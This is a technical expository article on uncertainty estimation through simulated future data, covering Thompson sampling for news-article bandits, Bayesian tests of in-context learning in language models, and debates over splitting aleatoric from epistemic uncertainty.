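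### The limit on regret

Let |A| be the number of articles. Cai and colleagues assume that articles are independent of each other and that the responses to each are exchangeable. They then state that the regret per round is at most

√(|A| ln|A| / 2T) + √(|A|/2 × excess loss)

The excess loss is the network's expected loss on one article's T responses minus that of exact forecasts, measured in nats. The first term accounts for the reward lost while learning which article is best. It equals the learning term in Wen and colleagues' bound divided by T, because the bound here is per round.

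The proof uses a hypothetical world in which readers respond exactly as the network forecasts. In that world the site has a perfect model and follows exact Thompson sampling, so the information argument behind Wen and colleagues' bound gives the first term. The real world differs only in the probability of each complete table of responses. By the chain rule, the errors of the individual forecasts add up to the total difference between the two distributions, which is |A| times the excess loss. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the expected regret can differ between the two worlds.

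The site can estimate its network's loss on past articles before showing a new one. Its own choices determine which responses it will see, and a network can be accurate on old data but poor on the data those choices produce. Exchangeability removes this problem because the site's choices change the order in which it would fill in a row of the table, but not the total forecast error over the row.

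The constant in the second term looks slightly too small. The proof assumes that regret per round lies between 0 and 1, but in a single game it can be negative, because a site that switches between articles can collect more clicks than any one article would have. Correcting for this at most doubles the second term.

The table gives the published bound for ten articles.

| Readers (T) | Exact forecasts | Excess loss of 0.001 nats |
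|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.339 | 0.410 |
| 1,000 | 0.107 | 0.178 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.105 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.081 |

An excess loss of 0.001 nats is hard to achieve because it is the total over all the responses to an article. If the network's excess loss were 0.001 nats on each of 1,000 responses, the total would be 1 nat and the second term would be 2.2, although regret per round can never exceed 1. The theorem shows that better forecasts lead to a better guarantee, but it is unlikely to give a useful number for a typical trained network.

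### Why a wrong first impression can last

Headlines are valuable because they let the site ignore most articles. If an article has less than a 1/T chance of being the best, Thompson sampling shows it to fewer than one of the T readers on average. Cai and colleagues prove a version of the bound for exact forecasts whose main term depends on the number of articles that could plausibly be the best, given their headlines. With 1,000 articles and 10,000 readers, the original bound is 0.59. If the headlines leave only 20 plausible articles, the new bound is 0.18.

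Because of the same behaviour, the network's mistakes can cause large regret. Suppose the site knows that half of readers click on a safe article. A risky article has a click rate of either 3/4 or 1/4, with equal probability, but the network wrongly gives the higher rate a probability of only 1/T², which is one in a million for T = 1,000 readers. The site shows the risky article only when it draws the higher rate, so it has about a 0.1% chance of ever showing it. The risky article is better half of the time, and the site then loses an average of 1/4 of a click per round. The expected regret is therefore about 1/8 per round, however large T is.

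Responses to the risky article would quickly correct the mistake. Each click triples the odds that the article's rate is 3/4, and each failure to click divides them by three. If the rate really is 3/4, it would take about 26 readers, on average, to raise the odds from one in a million to better than even. A site that received responses to every article would soon recover from a bad prior, but this site gets no responses to an article it doesn't show.

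The example keeps the regret constant by making the prior worse as T grows, which also makes the excess loss grow in proportion to ln T. If the network always gave the higher rate a probability of 1 in 1,000, the site would first try the risky article after about 1,000 readers on average. That delay would hardly matter in a game with a million readers, but it would be longer than a whole game with 500. The regret per round from this fixed mistake eventually fades, while the second term of the bound does not. Cai and colleagues claim only that the second term cannot shrink with T in general, not that the bound is tight in every case.

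### Comparing ways to simulate

Cai and colleagues first tested the method on artificial articles, each described by two numbers instead of a headline. Half the articles had click rates averaging between 4% and 10%, and the other half between 90% and 96%. The two numbers barely predicted which half an article was in, so each new article was like a slightly noisy version of coin B, with a forecast close to 50%.

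The experiment used 2,500 articles for training and averaged regret over 500 games with ten articles each. The flexible network's regret was almost as low as that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. The network with α and β did worse because its prior has the wrong shape for articles that are nearly all very good or very bad.

They then compared five ways of choosing with the same trained flexible network:

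| Rule | How it chooses an article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Highest forecast | Explores too little |
| Epsilon-greedy | Highest forecast 90% of the time, otherwise at random | Never stops exploring at random |
| One response | Highest single simulated response | Regret grows linearly |
| Independent responses | Highest average of 500 draws from the current forecast | Almost the same as greedy |
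| Sequential responses | Highest average when each of 500 simulated responses affects the next | Low regret |

Several earlier papers had proposed simulating one response. Cai and colleagues point out that those papers tested this method on problems with almost no noise in the rewards. With noisy rewards, the method fails for the same reason as in the two-arm experiment. Even after a site using it has learned that two articles have click rates of 95% and 90%, the site picks the worse one 47% of the time if it breaks ties at random.

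Averaging independent responses causes the opposite problem. The average of 500 draws from a 50% forecast is close to 50%, whether the article is like coin A or coin B. After a reader clicks on one article, its forecast rises to about 88%, so the site has little reason to try an untested one. With sequential responses, the average for an untested article is high about half the time, so the site tries it and may discover that it is better. The two rules use the same network and the same number of simulated responses, and differ only in whether each response affects the next.

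### Tests with real headlines

For a more realistic test, Cai and colleagues used about 11,400 articles from a public Microsoft dataset of news clicks. They trained on 80% of the articles, using a small language model to read the headlines, and drew ten of the remaining articles for each of 500 games. They kept the real headlines and the real ranking of click rates, but shifted the rates to centre on 50%, which sped up learning. At click rates around 5%, each response would give only about a fifth as much information about an article's log-odds of a click.

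The methods that read headlines had the lowest regret, but only by a modest margin. Even Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, which ignores both the headlines and the past articles, did not have much higher regret. Cai and colleagues think text would help more in other applications.

The uncertainty estimates were the stronger result. For each of 2,280 articles that it had not trained on, the network simulated many completed averages from the headline alone to form an interval for the article's click rate. The intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, without later adjustment. An ensemble of 50 ordinary networks did extremely badly on this test.

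The ensemble failed because its networks learned only from headlines and single responses. Like the X-rays with one label each, such data can show the average click rate for a style of headline, but not how much individual articles differ from that average. Sequences of responses to the same article do show this. Adding random prior functions to the ensemble gave roughly correct intervals, but only after tuning.

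Cai and colleagues also compared their method with training a network to predict the best article directly, which is another way to do Thompson sampling. On the artificial articles, the two did about equally well with 2,500 training articles, but forecasting responses worked much better with only 25. They suggest that this is because the responses show how much better one article is than another, and not only their order.

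### Readers with different interests

Looking for a single best article works poorly if some readers want sport and others want politics. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to readers with known characteristics. The site again completes the table, but each forecast now also depends on the reader. It then treats all the responses in the completed table as real and uses them to fit a policy, which is a rule that assigns an article to each type of reader. The site uses this policy only for the current reader, and simulates the missing responses again for the next one.

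The site can fit the policy with any method, including one that limits how often an article appears or requires fair treatment of different groups. Regret is then the loss relative to the policy the same method would fit to a table of real responses.

The new bound on regret per round is

√(|A| × H / 2T) + √(2 × excess loss)

where the excess loss now covers all the articles together. H is the entropy, in nats, of the fitted policy's choices for all T readers, given the headlines and the readers' characteristics. If the policy gives everyone the same article, H is at most ln|A| and the first term is the same as before. If it divides readers into five groups and picks an article for each, H is at most 5 ln|A|. With ten articles and 500 readers, this raises the first term from 0.15 to 0.34. A more detailed policy may earn more clicks, but the site needs more readers to learn it.

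Zhang and colleagues tested the method in games with ten articles and 500 readers, each described by five numbers. In one test the articles had real headlines, but a formula generated the clicks from the readers' characteristics and how positive and formal each headline was. The method had much lower regret than greedy, epsilon-greedy and a third rule that used the same network without simulating sequences. It also beat two standard methods that learned only from the current readers. Networks trained on more data had lower prediction loss and generally led to lower regret, which is consistent with the theorem.

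The theorem assumes that the site knows how readers' characteristics are distributed. In the experiments, the method even had the characteristics of all 500 readers in advance, which a real site would not have.

### The cost of long simulations

With ten articles and 10,000 readers, the site must simulate nearly 100,000 responses to complete the table before the first reader sees an article, then start again for the next reader. Cai and colleagues therefore simulated only 500 responses per article in most of their experiments, which is still 5,000 responses for each reader, or 50 million over the day. The site can simulate different articles at the same time, but it must simulate the responses to any one article in sequence because each depends on those before it.

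On the news data, stopping at 500 simulated responses gave about the same regret as completing the table. Shorter simulations had higher regret, but beyond a certain length, more responses made almost no difference. For an article whose click rate is known to be 50%, the average of 500 simulated responses still has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A site needs longer simulations to distinguish articles whose click rates differ by less than this.

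Cai and colleagues suggest running the simulations in advance and training a second network to imitate the resulting choices. The site could then choose an article with a single calculation. They did not test this. Their experiments also assumed plentiful records of past responses, but a real site's records may be sparse and may over-represent the readers its earlier system chose for each article.

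## Language models that predict from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given the symptoms and diagnoses of twenty patients and the symptoms of another, it can forecast the missing diagnosis. To find out how much of the model's uncertainty is epistemic, a user could have it simulate further patients, as the news site did with readers' clicks. But the news site's network had trained on the kind of sequences it had to continue. A general language model trains mostly on ordinary text, so its successive forecasts may not be consistent with one another in the way Bayesian forecasts are.

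Simulation can work well when the training matches the task. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer on coin tosses, drawing each coin's chance of heads from a uniform prior. They gave it 32 tosses with 5 heads, let it simulate many continuations, and recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares closely matched the exact posterior, which has mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.06. With an empty prompt, the same procedure recovered the uniform prior.

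The prior that a transformer acquires can differ from the one that generated its training data. Earlier researchers trained transformers on sequences from a limited set of tasks, such as a fixed list of biased coins. When the set was small, the forecasts resembled those of a Bayesian who considers only the tasks in it. With more tasks, they came to resemble those of a Bayesian who also allows for new ones, although the narrower prior would have predicted the training data better. Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift in the priors and posteriors they recovered by simulation.

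### Order invariance and the martingale property

If the data are exchangeable, a Bayesian's forecasts have two properties. The first is order invariance, which means that rearranging the past examples does not change the forecast. The second is the martingale property, which the news site's simulations also needed. It means that simulated data do not change the forecast on average. Equivalently, the forecast for the next observation is also the forecast for any later one, as long as nobody has seen the observations in between.

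Mittal and colleagues give an example of a model with order invariance but not the martingale property. The model gives heads a probability of 2/3 on each of the first two tosses, whatever the result of the first. Its forecast for the third toss depends only on the number of heads so far:

| First two tosses | Forecast of heads on the third |
|---|---|
| Two heads | 0 |
| One head and one tail | 1/2 |
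| Two tails | 1 |

Suppose the first toss lands heads. The forecast for the second toss is 2/3, but the average forecast for the third is (2/3)(0) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/6. After a first tail the two are equal, since (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(1) = 2/3, but the property must hold after every possible history. The tosses are not exchangeable either, since heads, heads, tails has probability 4/9 and heads, tails, heads has probability 1/9.

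The martingale property does not imply order invariance. The earlier rule that moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards each new result has the martingale property, but its forecast depends on the order of the results. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.495 after a head and then a tail, and 0.505 after a tail and then a head.

For yes/no data, the martingale property and order invariance together guarantee exchangeability. The martingale property makes "yes, no" as likely as "no, yes" after any history, and order invariance means that swapping the two does not affect later forecasts. Repeated swaps of neighbours can produce any order, so all orders of the same observations are equally likely.

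With three or more outcomes, forecasts can have both properties and the probability of a sequence can still depend on its order. Suppose a wheel's first result is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Each later result is either the first result or the number after it (1 comes after 3), at even odds. The forecasts never drift, and they are the same for every ordering of the past results that can occur. But 1 followed by 2 has probability 1/6, while 2 followed by 1 is impossible.

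### Order-invariant and causal transformers

An ordinary transformer is causal, meaning it processes each example using only the examples before it, so its forecasts can depend on the order of the examples. Several researchers have built transformers that process each past example using all the others, which makes the forecasts order-invariant. They assumed that this also made the forecasts exchangeable, but the three-toss case shows that order-invariant forecasts need not be exchangeable.

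Order invariance also makes simulation slower. A causal transformer can store its calculations for earlier observations and reuse them to simulate the next one. In the order-invariant design, each new observation changes the calculations for all the others, so the transformer has to repeat them. The computation for a sequence of length T therefore grows with T³ instead of T².

Mittal and colleagues compared the two designs on noisy points from randomly generated smooth curves. Both designs made about equally good joint forecasts on sequences no longer than those in training. When transformers trained on sequences of up to 15 points had to continue longer ones, the causal design did about 10% better. It also needed up to 20% less training data.

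Ye and Namkoong had found the opposite. In their experiments, an order-invariant design recovered a posterior much more accurately than an ordinary transformer with 41 times as many parameters. They measured how close the simulated posterior was to the exact one, whereas Mittal and colleagues mainly scored forecasts. Both studies used small transformers and artificial data, so they don't show which design would be better for decisions.

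### Testing language models for drift

Many researchers had described in-context learning as approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this claim on six models: Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of GPT-3. They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it adds simulated patients, the company's conclusion may depend on which patient the model fills in first.

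The prompts contained coin tosses, normally distributed numbers, or short statements about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Each model simulated many continuations, which had to pass two checks. First, the average simulated value should stay the same along the continuation. Second, each value should have the same covariance with the next value as with later ones, since in a Bayesian model both covariances equal the variance of θ.

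After 50 real coin tosses, most models passed when they simulated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common when the models simulated 100 more. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted in the main test. For the test with patients, Falck and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both deviated from the Bayesian model.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the spread of the simulated averages shrank as the prompt included more tosses. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate. They suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse on coins because they were later trained to follow instructions.

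A model is more likely to make an error in a longer simulation. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step simulations and 63% of 100-step simulations.

Drift is a problem for a player who chooses between arms by averaging J simulated rewards. Suppose an arm is known to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, but the model's forecast rises by 0.002 with each simulated reward. With J = 100, the average is too high by 0.1, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise in that average. Simulating more rewards would reduce the noise but increase the error from drift.

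### Later tests

The models that Falck and colleagues tested date from 2020 to 2023. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much this worsens their forecasts. Suppose the correct forecast is 50%, and the model gives 60% for one order of the examples and 40% for another. Each forecast has an average log loss 0.03 bits higher than the correct one, but the average of the two forecasts is correct. In general, the expected log loss from using one random order equals that of the averaged forecast plus a penalty for order sensitivity, which is never negative.

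After 256 coin tosses, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was higher than that of exact Bayesian forecasts, by 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. These figures are for forecasts mixed with 1% of a uniform forecast, to avoid probabilities near zero. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the observed share of heads, especially when the prompt contained few examples.

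Such errors matter little in forecasting, but they are large compared with the epistemic uncertainty someone might want to measure. After 256 tosses, the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the next toss, which is the mutual information between that toss and θ, is about 0.003 bits. The forecast error is roughly four to seven times as large. Good forecasts therefore do not show that a model's simulated futures have the right spread.

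Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for drift in a more typical use of language models. They asked Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. In their example with Llama, the average forecast drifted over the first five or so answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with a few "seed" answers, which the model had given independently to the question alone, greatly reduced the drift.

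The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama answered correctly on three standard tests.

| Source of the forecast | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 59.2 | 77.8 | 74.0 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |

Without seeds, the forecasts settled on worse answers, so a stable forecast is not necessarily a good one. With five seeds, accuracy was the same as when the model was asked once, and the log score was much better because the single forecasts were overconfident. But on CommonsenseQA, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 11 to 20 percentage points.

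Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models so that their early forecasts matched their later ones. This greatly reduced the drift and hardly changed accuracy. However, a model that always gave the same forecast, whatever its earlier answers, would have no drift at all. Its simulated answers would behave like tosses of coin A, with no epistemic uncertainty, even if the model had no information about the question. Kim and colleagues accordingly describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

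### A bound from one extra question

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, avoid long simulations by adding a single extra question to the prompt. To split the uncertainty about an answer Y, their method does the following:

1. Choose an extra question, usually one similar to the original.
2. Forecast its answer, U.
3. For each possible U, add the extra question and that answer to the prompt, and forecast Y again.
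4. Average the entropies of the new forecasts, weighted by the probability of each U.

The average is an upper bound on the aleatoric part of the entropy. Learning θ as well as U cannot increase the expected entropy of Y, and once θ is known, U gives no further information about Y. Therefore

H(Y | U) ≥ H(Y | U, θ) = H(Y | θ)

Subtracting the average from the total entropy leaves I(Y; U), the mutual information between the two answers, which is a lower bound on the epistemic part. The method tries several extra questions and keeps the one that gives the tightest bounds.

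With coins, the extra question is another toss. For coin B, one simulated toss removes all the uncertainty, so the bound on the aleatoric part is zero, which is its true value. For a coin with a uniform prior, one toss moves the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3. Either forecast has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the bound is 0.92 bits, while the true aleatoric part is 0.72 bits. The method therefore identifies only 0.08 of the 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

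The same method works with variances. In the normal model, an extra observation of the same quantity gives a lower bound of v²/(v + w) on the epistemic variance. This is 0.81 when v is 0.9 and w is 0.1, but only 0.01 when v is 0.1 and w is 0.9, so the method misses most of the epistemic uncertainty when the noise is high.

The bounds hold only if the forecasts are Bayesian. Suppose a model's forecast rises from 50% to 90% whenever the prompt gets longer, whatever the extra answer is. The forecast's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and the method would wrongly count this drop as epistemic uncertainty. To limit such errors, Jayasekera and colleagues reject any extra question that changes the average forecast by more than a set amount, and they average the forecasts over several random orders of the examples. These steps enforce the martingale property and order invariance only approximately,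 and only for the forecasts that the method uses.

With Qwen2.5 and 15 examples in the prompt, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low near the examples and higher far from them. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was highest near the boundary between classes. The method was less successful at detecting which yes/no questions came from a different dataset than the examples. Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of six comparisons, but it did worse than random guessing in three of the six.

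Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, designed two tests that should each change only one kind of uncertainty. Flipping the labels of some examples makes the task noisier, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty. Asking questions unlike the examples should raise epistemic uncertainty. In small models, both estimates changed in both tests, while larger models separated the two kinds of uncertainty better.

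Chung and colleagues also propose estimating aleatoric uncertainty from a model's internal activity. They add up the outputs of the components that matter most for the task, feed the sum back into the model, and take the entropy of the resulting forecast. On vocabulary questions, the correlation between this estimate and the share of flipped labels rose from 0.17 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.80 in the largest. But the total entropy of the ordinary forecast did almost as well, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.73. Flipping labels tests whether a measure responds to noise, and total entropy does too.

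### Using the record of past forecasts

The real examples in the prompt already show how quickly a model learns. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, by Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), estimates epistemic variance from how much each example changed the forecast. If Δₖ is the change in the forecast after the k-th of n examples, the estimate is

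(1/n²) × (1²Δ₁² + 2²Δ₂² + … + n²Δₙ²)

The coin with a uniform prior shows why this works. The k-th toss changes the forecast by the difference between the result and the previous forecast, divided by k + 2. Multiplying the change by k roughly cancels this division, so each term is close to a squared forecast error, which averages about θ(1 − θ). The estimate is therefore about θ(1 − θ)/n, the approximate variance of the posterior after many tosses.

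Fortini and colleagues applied the formula to TabPFN, a transformer that predicts missing entries in small tables after training on millions of artificial ones. Earlier tests showed that TabPFN violates the martingale property. The new estimate requires weaker conditions, which allow drifts in opposite directions to cancel out. Its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should when the tables were large enough.

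Simulating a future is harder for tables because each new row also needs inputs, which TabPFN does not forecast. *TabMGP* (2025) draws these inputs at random from the existing rows, but it relies on the martingale property. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) tests a related condition across the columns of a table, finds that models of this type violate it, and concludes that methods which assume consistent forecasts need to check that the forecasts are consistent.

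### Exploration in bandit problems

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tests exploration directly. The prompt describes a bandit problem and lists the results so far, and the language model chooses the next arm. A poor choice could come from bad forecasts or from using them badly.

Jayasekera and colleagues kept the language model the same and changed how its forecasts determined the choice. There were five arms, one of which paid off more often than the others by 20 percentage points. The player chose the arm with the highest value of

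forecast reward + α × uncertainty

where α sets how strongly the player favours uncertain arms. The table compares using the total variance of the forecast as the uncertainty with using the estimated epistemic variance. "Lost the best arm" gives the share of games in which the player never chose the best arm in the second half.

| Chance of reward (best arm, others) | α | Regret per round, total | Regret per round, epistemic | Lost the best arm, total | Lost the best arm, epistemic |
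|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.124 | 70% | 0% |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 5 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 2 | 0.076 | 0.050 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 5 | 0.151 | 0.092 | 70% | 0% |

Epistemic variance had lower average regret in four of the six settings and never lost the best arm. The averages are imprecise because regret varied a lot between games.

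Better forecasts would not have fixed the rule based on total variance. Even a player who knew that the best arm pays off 80% of the time and the others 60% would choose a worse arm in every round under this rule with α = 5. The total variances are 0.16 and 0.24, so the best arm scores 0.8 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.6, while the others score 0.6 + 5 × 0.24 = 1.8.

Total variance also doesn't account for how often the player has tried an arm, because for a yes/no reward it depends only on the forecast. An arm with an unlucky start therefore gets no bonus for having been tried only a few times, and the player may never return to it. The problem comes from failing to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, not from the model's forecasts. Fortini and colleagues point out that some methods for choosing experiments with TabPFN have the same problem and explore noisy regions too much.

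When the language model chose arms itself, with a prompt from the 2024 test, its regret per round was between 0.076 and 0.107. UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for arms with few trials, had a regret of 0.094 per round. Neither ever abandoned the best arm.

Language models explore less in some other settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model repeatedly chose one of two other models to answer arithmetic questions, without knowing either model's abilities. The paper reports that language models often explore little when they work with others, and proposes letting a bandit algorithm choose the partner instead.

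A model that keeps using the same partner may forecast both partners' success accurately and always pick the partner with the higher forecast, as a greedy player would. In that case, adding a bonus for epistemic uncertainty would help. Or its forecasts may respond too weakly to the results, and a bonus calculated from them would be wrong too. The model's choices alone can't distinguish these explanations. It would help to ask the model to forecast each partner's next answer and compare its forecasts with exact Bayesian ones for the same record.

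## When more data of the same kind does not help

A shopkeeper can learn a courier's average time by recording more deliveries, and a news site can learn an article's click rate by showing it to more readers. Some epistemic uncertainty does not shrink this way, because the usual data are unrelated to the missing fact. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which no amount of the usual data helps, but one observation from another source resolves the uncertainty.

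### A hidden fact about children

In a medical version of Young's case, a hospital has tried a drug only on adults, half of whom recover. Either every child would recover on the drug or none would, with equal probability. The adults' results do not depend on which is true. The hospital wants to forecast the result for the first child who takes the drug.

The forecast for a child's result is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Anyone who knew J, the hidden fact about children, could predict the result with certainty, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the full bit is epistemic. Any sequence of n adult results has probability 1/2ⁿ under both values of J, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds on J even. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore still 1 bit after a million adult results, but observing one child's result reduces it to 0.

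In a noisier version, the recovery rate for children is either 90% or 10%. The uncertainty about whether a child recovers is then 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits epistemic. Observing adults still provides no information about which rate is correct, while observing each child provides a good deal.

| Patients tested | Average epistemic uncertainty about the next child (bits) |
|---|---|
| Any number of adults | 0.53 |
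| 1 child | 0.21 |
| 2 children | 0.12 |
| 5 children | 0.02 |
| 10 children | 0.001 |

Including a few children may not make the usual data much more useful. In the noiseless version, if one patient in 10,000 is a child, the average uncertainty remaining after n patients is 0.9999ⁿ bits, where 0.9999ⁿ is the probability that none of them was a child. This is 0.90 bits after 1,000 patients and 0.37 bits after 10,000.

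Young argues that the case exposes a contradiction. Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but they measure it by mutual information, which here stays at 1 bit forever. Young accepts the reply that "more data" can include data on children, but points out that whether uncertainty can be reduced then depends on which data someone can obtain. A system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of its usual data does not account for this.

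### Three parts instead of two

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the hidden facts were known. Sample-reducible uncertainty is the epistemic part that unlimited data from the usual source would remove. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is the epistemic part that disappears only with data from a different source.

All three can occur together. Suppose a child's recovery time is the sum of a drug effect common to all patients (variance 4), an extra effect common to all children (variance 3), and individual noise (variance 9). An adult's recovery time is the drug effect plus individual noise of variance 9.

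| Data collected | Sample-reducible variance | Mechanism-reducible variance | Aleatoric variance | Total for the next child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 9 adults | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 12.8 |
| Unlimited adults | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Unlimited children | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

At a children's hospital, the usual data would remove all 7 units of epistemic variance, so none of it would be mechanism-reducible.

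Young also proves that new data can increase the epistemic part. For example, a sensor might report only whether J matches a separate fair coin toss. Before the report, knowing J would not help predict the toss, but afterwards it would determine it, so the mutual information between J and the toss rises from 0 to 1 bit. The forecast of the toss is still 50%, so the total uncertainty is unchanged and one bit has moved from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part. This can happen because J leaves out something else that links the data to the outcome. If θ covers everything that links them, the aleatoric part stays fixed on average and new data cannot raise the average epistemic part.

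### What joint forecasts of the usual data leave out

The hospital's joint forecast of two adults gives each of the four pairs of results a probability of 1/4. The two-observation test correctly indicates that the hospital has nothing left to learn about adults. The joint forecast of one adult and one child also gives every pair a probability of 1/4, so testing the adult would not change the forecast for the child.

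A joint forecast for two children, by contrast, gives probability 1/2 to both recovering and 1/2 to neither recovering in the noiseless version, as for coin B. In the noisy version, the two children have the same result with probability 0.82. The covariance of their results is 0.16, which equals the variance of a recovery rate equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9.

Predicting more observations jointly therefore helps only if they include the right kind of observation. Simulating a thousand adults would always give a recovery rate near 50%, whatever the recovery rate in children. The hospital has to simulate children, and because it has no data on them, the results depend on its prior. A model trained only on adults might treat each child as an independent coin toss, in which case its simulations would show no uncertainty that more data could reduce.

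Ensembles can also fail to detect epistemic uncertainty. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated problems like the noisy version, each with its own hidden fact, twelve uninformative results and one informative one. The true epistemic uncertainty was always 0.368 nats, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every network had learned the correct forecast of 50%. Calibration tests would not detect the problem. As with the X-rays that had one label each, the training data never included two informative results from the same problem.

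### Several meanings for two words

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the field's difficulties go beyond reducibility. They find that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for at least four quantities: the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the expected entropy given θ, and the entropy the forecast would have after unlimited data. "Epistemic uncertainty" can mean the entropy of the parameters, their mutual information with the next outcome, or the amount by which unlimited data would lower the forecast's entropy.

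These quantities can differ even for one coin. With a uniform prior, the expected entropy given θ is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28 bits before the first toss, whatever the coin's true bias. The long-run figures depend on the actual coin:

| True chance of heads | Entropy of the forecast after unlimited tosses (bits) | Reduction from the initial 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
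| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mutual information is the average reduction over the prior, and may be far from the reduction for any particular coin. The entropy of the parameters differs from both. If a model's forecast depends only on the sum of two weights, data can determine the sum, and therefore the forecast, while leaving each weight uncertain.

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also overlap. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) reports Mucsányi and colleagues' comparison of twelve methods. For every method, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999, so they ranked inputs in nearly the same order.

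### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to replace the two-way split with a calculation that begins with the decision someone has to make:

1. Choose a loss, which gives the cost of each action for each possible outcome.
2. Find the action with the lowest expected loss under current beliefs.
3. Use the expected loss of that action as the measure of uncertainty.
4. Specify what new data will arrive, from which source, and how the model will learn from them.
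5. Calculate the average uncertainty after those data. The expected fall is the reducible part, relative to those data.

With squared error, the action is a single number a as the prediction of an outcome z. Its expected loss is

E[(a − z)²] = Var(z) + (a − E[z])²

The best prediction is the mean, and the uncertainty is the variance. In the normal model, m more observations reduce this uncertainty by

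mv²/(w + mv)

Observing four deliveries reduces the variance by 2 for the shopkeeper's familiar courier (v = 4, w = 16) and by 15.1 for the new one (v = 16, w = 4).

With log loss, the action is to assign a probability to each possible outcome, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The expected loss is the entropy of the forecaster's belief about the outcome, plus a penalty that is zero only if the forecast matches that belief. Reporting that belief is therefore best, and the uncertainty is its entropy. For the coin with a uniform prior, the uncertainty is 1 bit. One toss reduces it by 0.08 bits on average, ten tosses by 0.22 bits and unlimited tosses by 0.28 bits.

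Different decisions lead to different measures of uncertainty. In the earlier choice between the coin with a uniform prior and a sure 0.7, one test toss reduces the average entropy of the forecast but cannot change the choice. It therefore does not reduce the expected loss, so for that decision none of the uncertainty is reducible by one toss.

For the drug with a hidden effect on children, step 4 makes the source explicit. Under log loss, observing any number of adults does not reduce the uncertainty about a child, while observing one child reduces it by 1 bit. Under squared error, the reductions are 0 and 1/4. The definition therefore covers Young's distinction without a third category.

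New data reduce uncertainty on average, but particular data can increase it. After nine heads and one tail, for example, another tail raises the entropy of the forecast from 0.65 to 0.78 bits. Calculating the average correctly also requires knowing how the real data will arise. In practice, the learner has to simulate them from its own model, and Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that the error is likely to grow with the amount of simulated data. They therefore recommend estimating the effect of a limited amount of new data instead of splitting the uncertainty as if data were unlimited.

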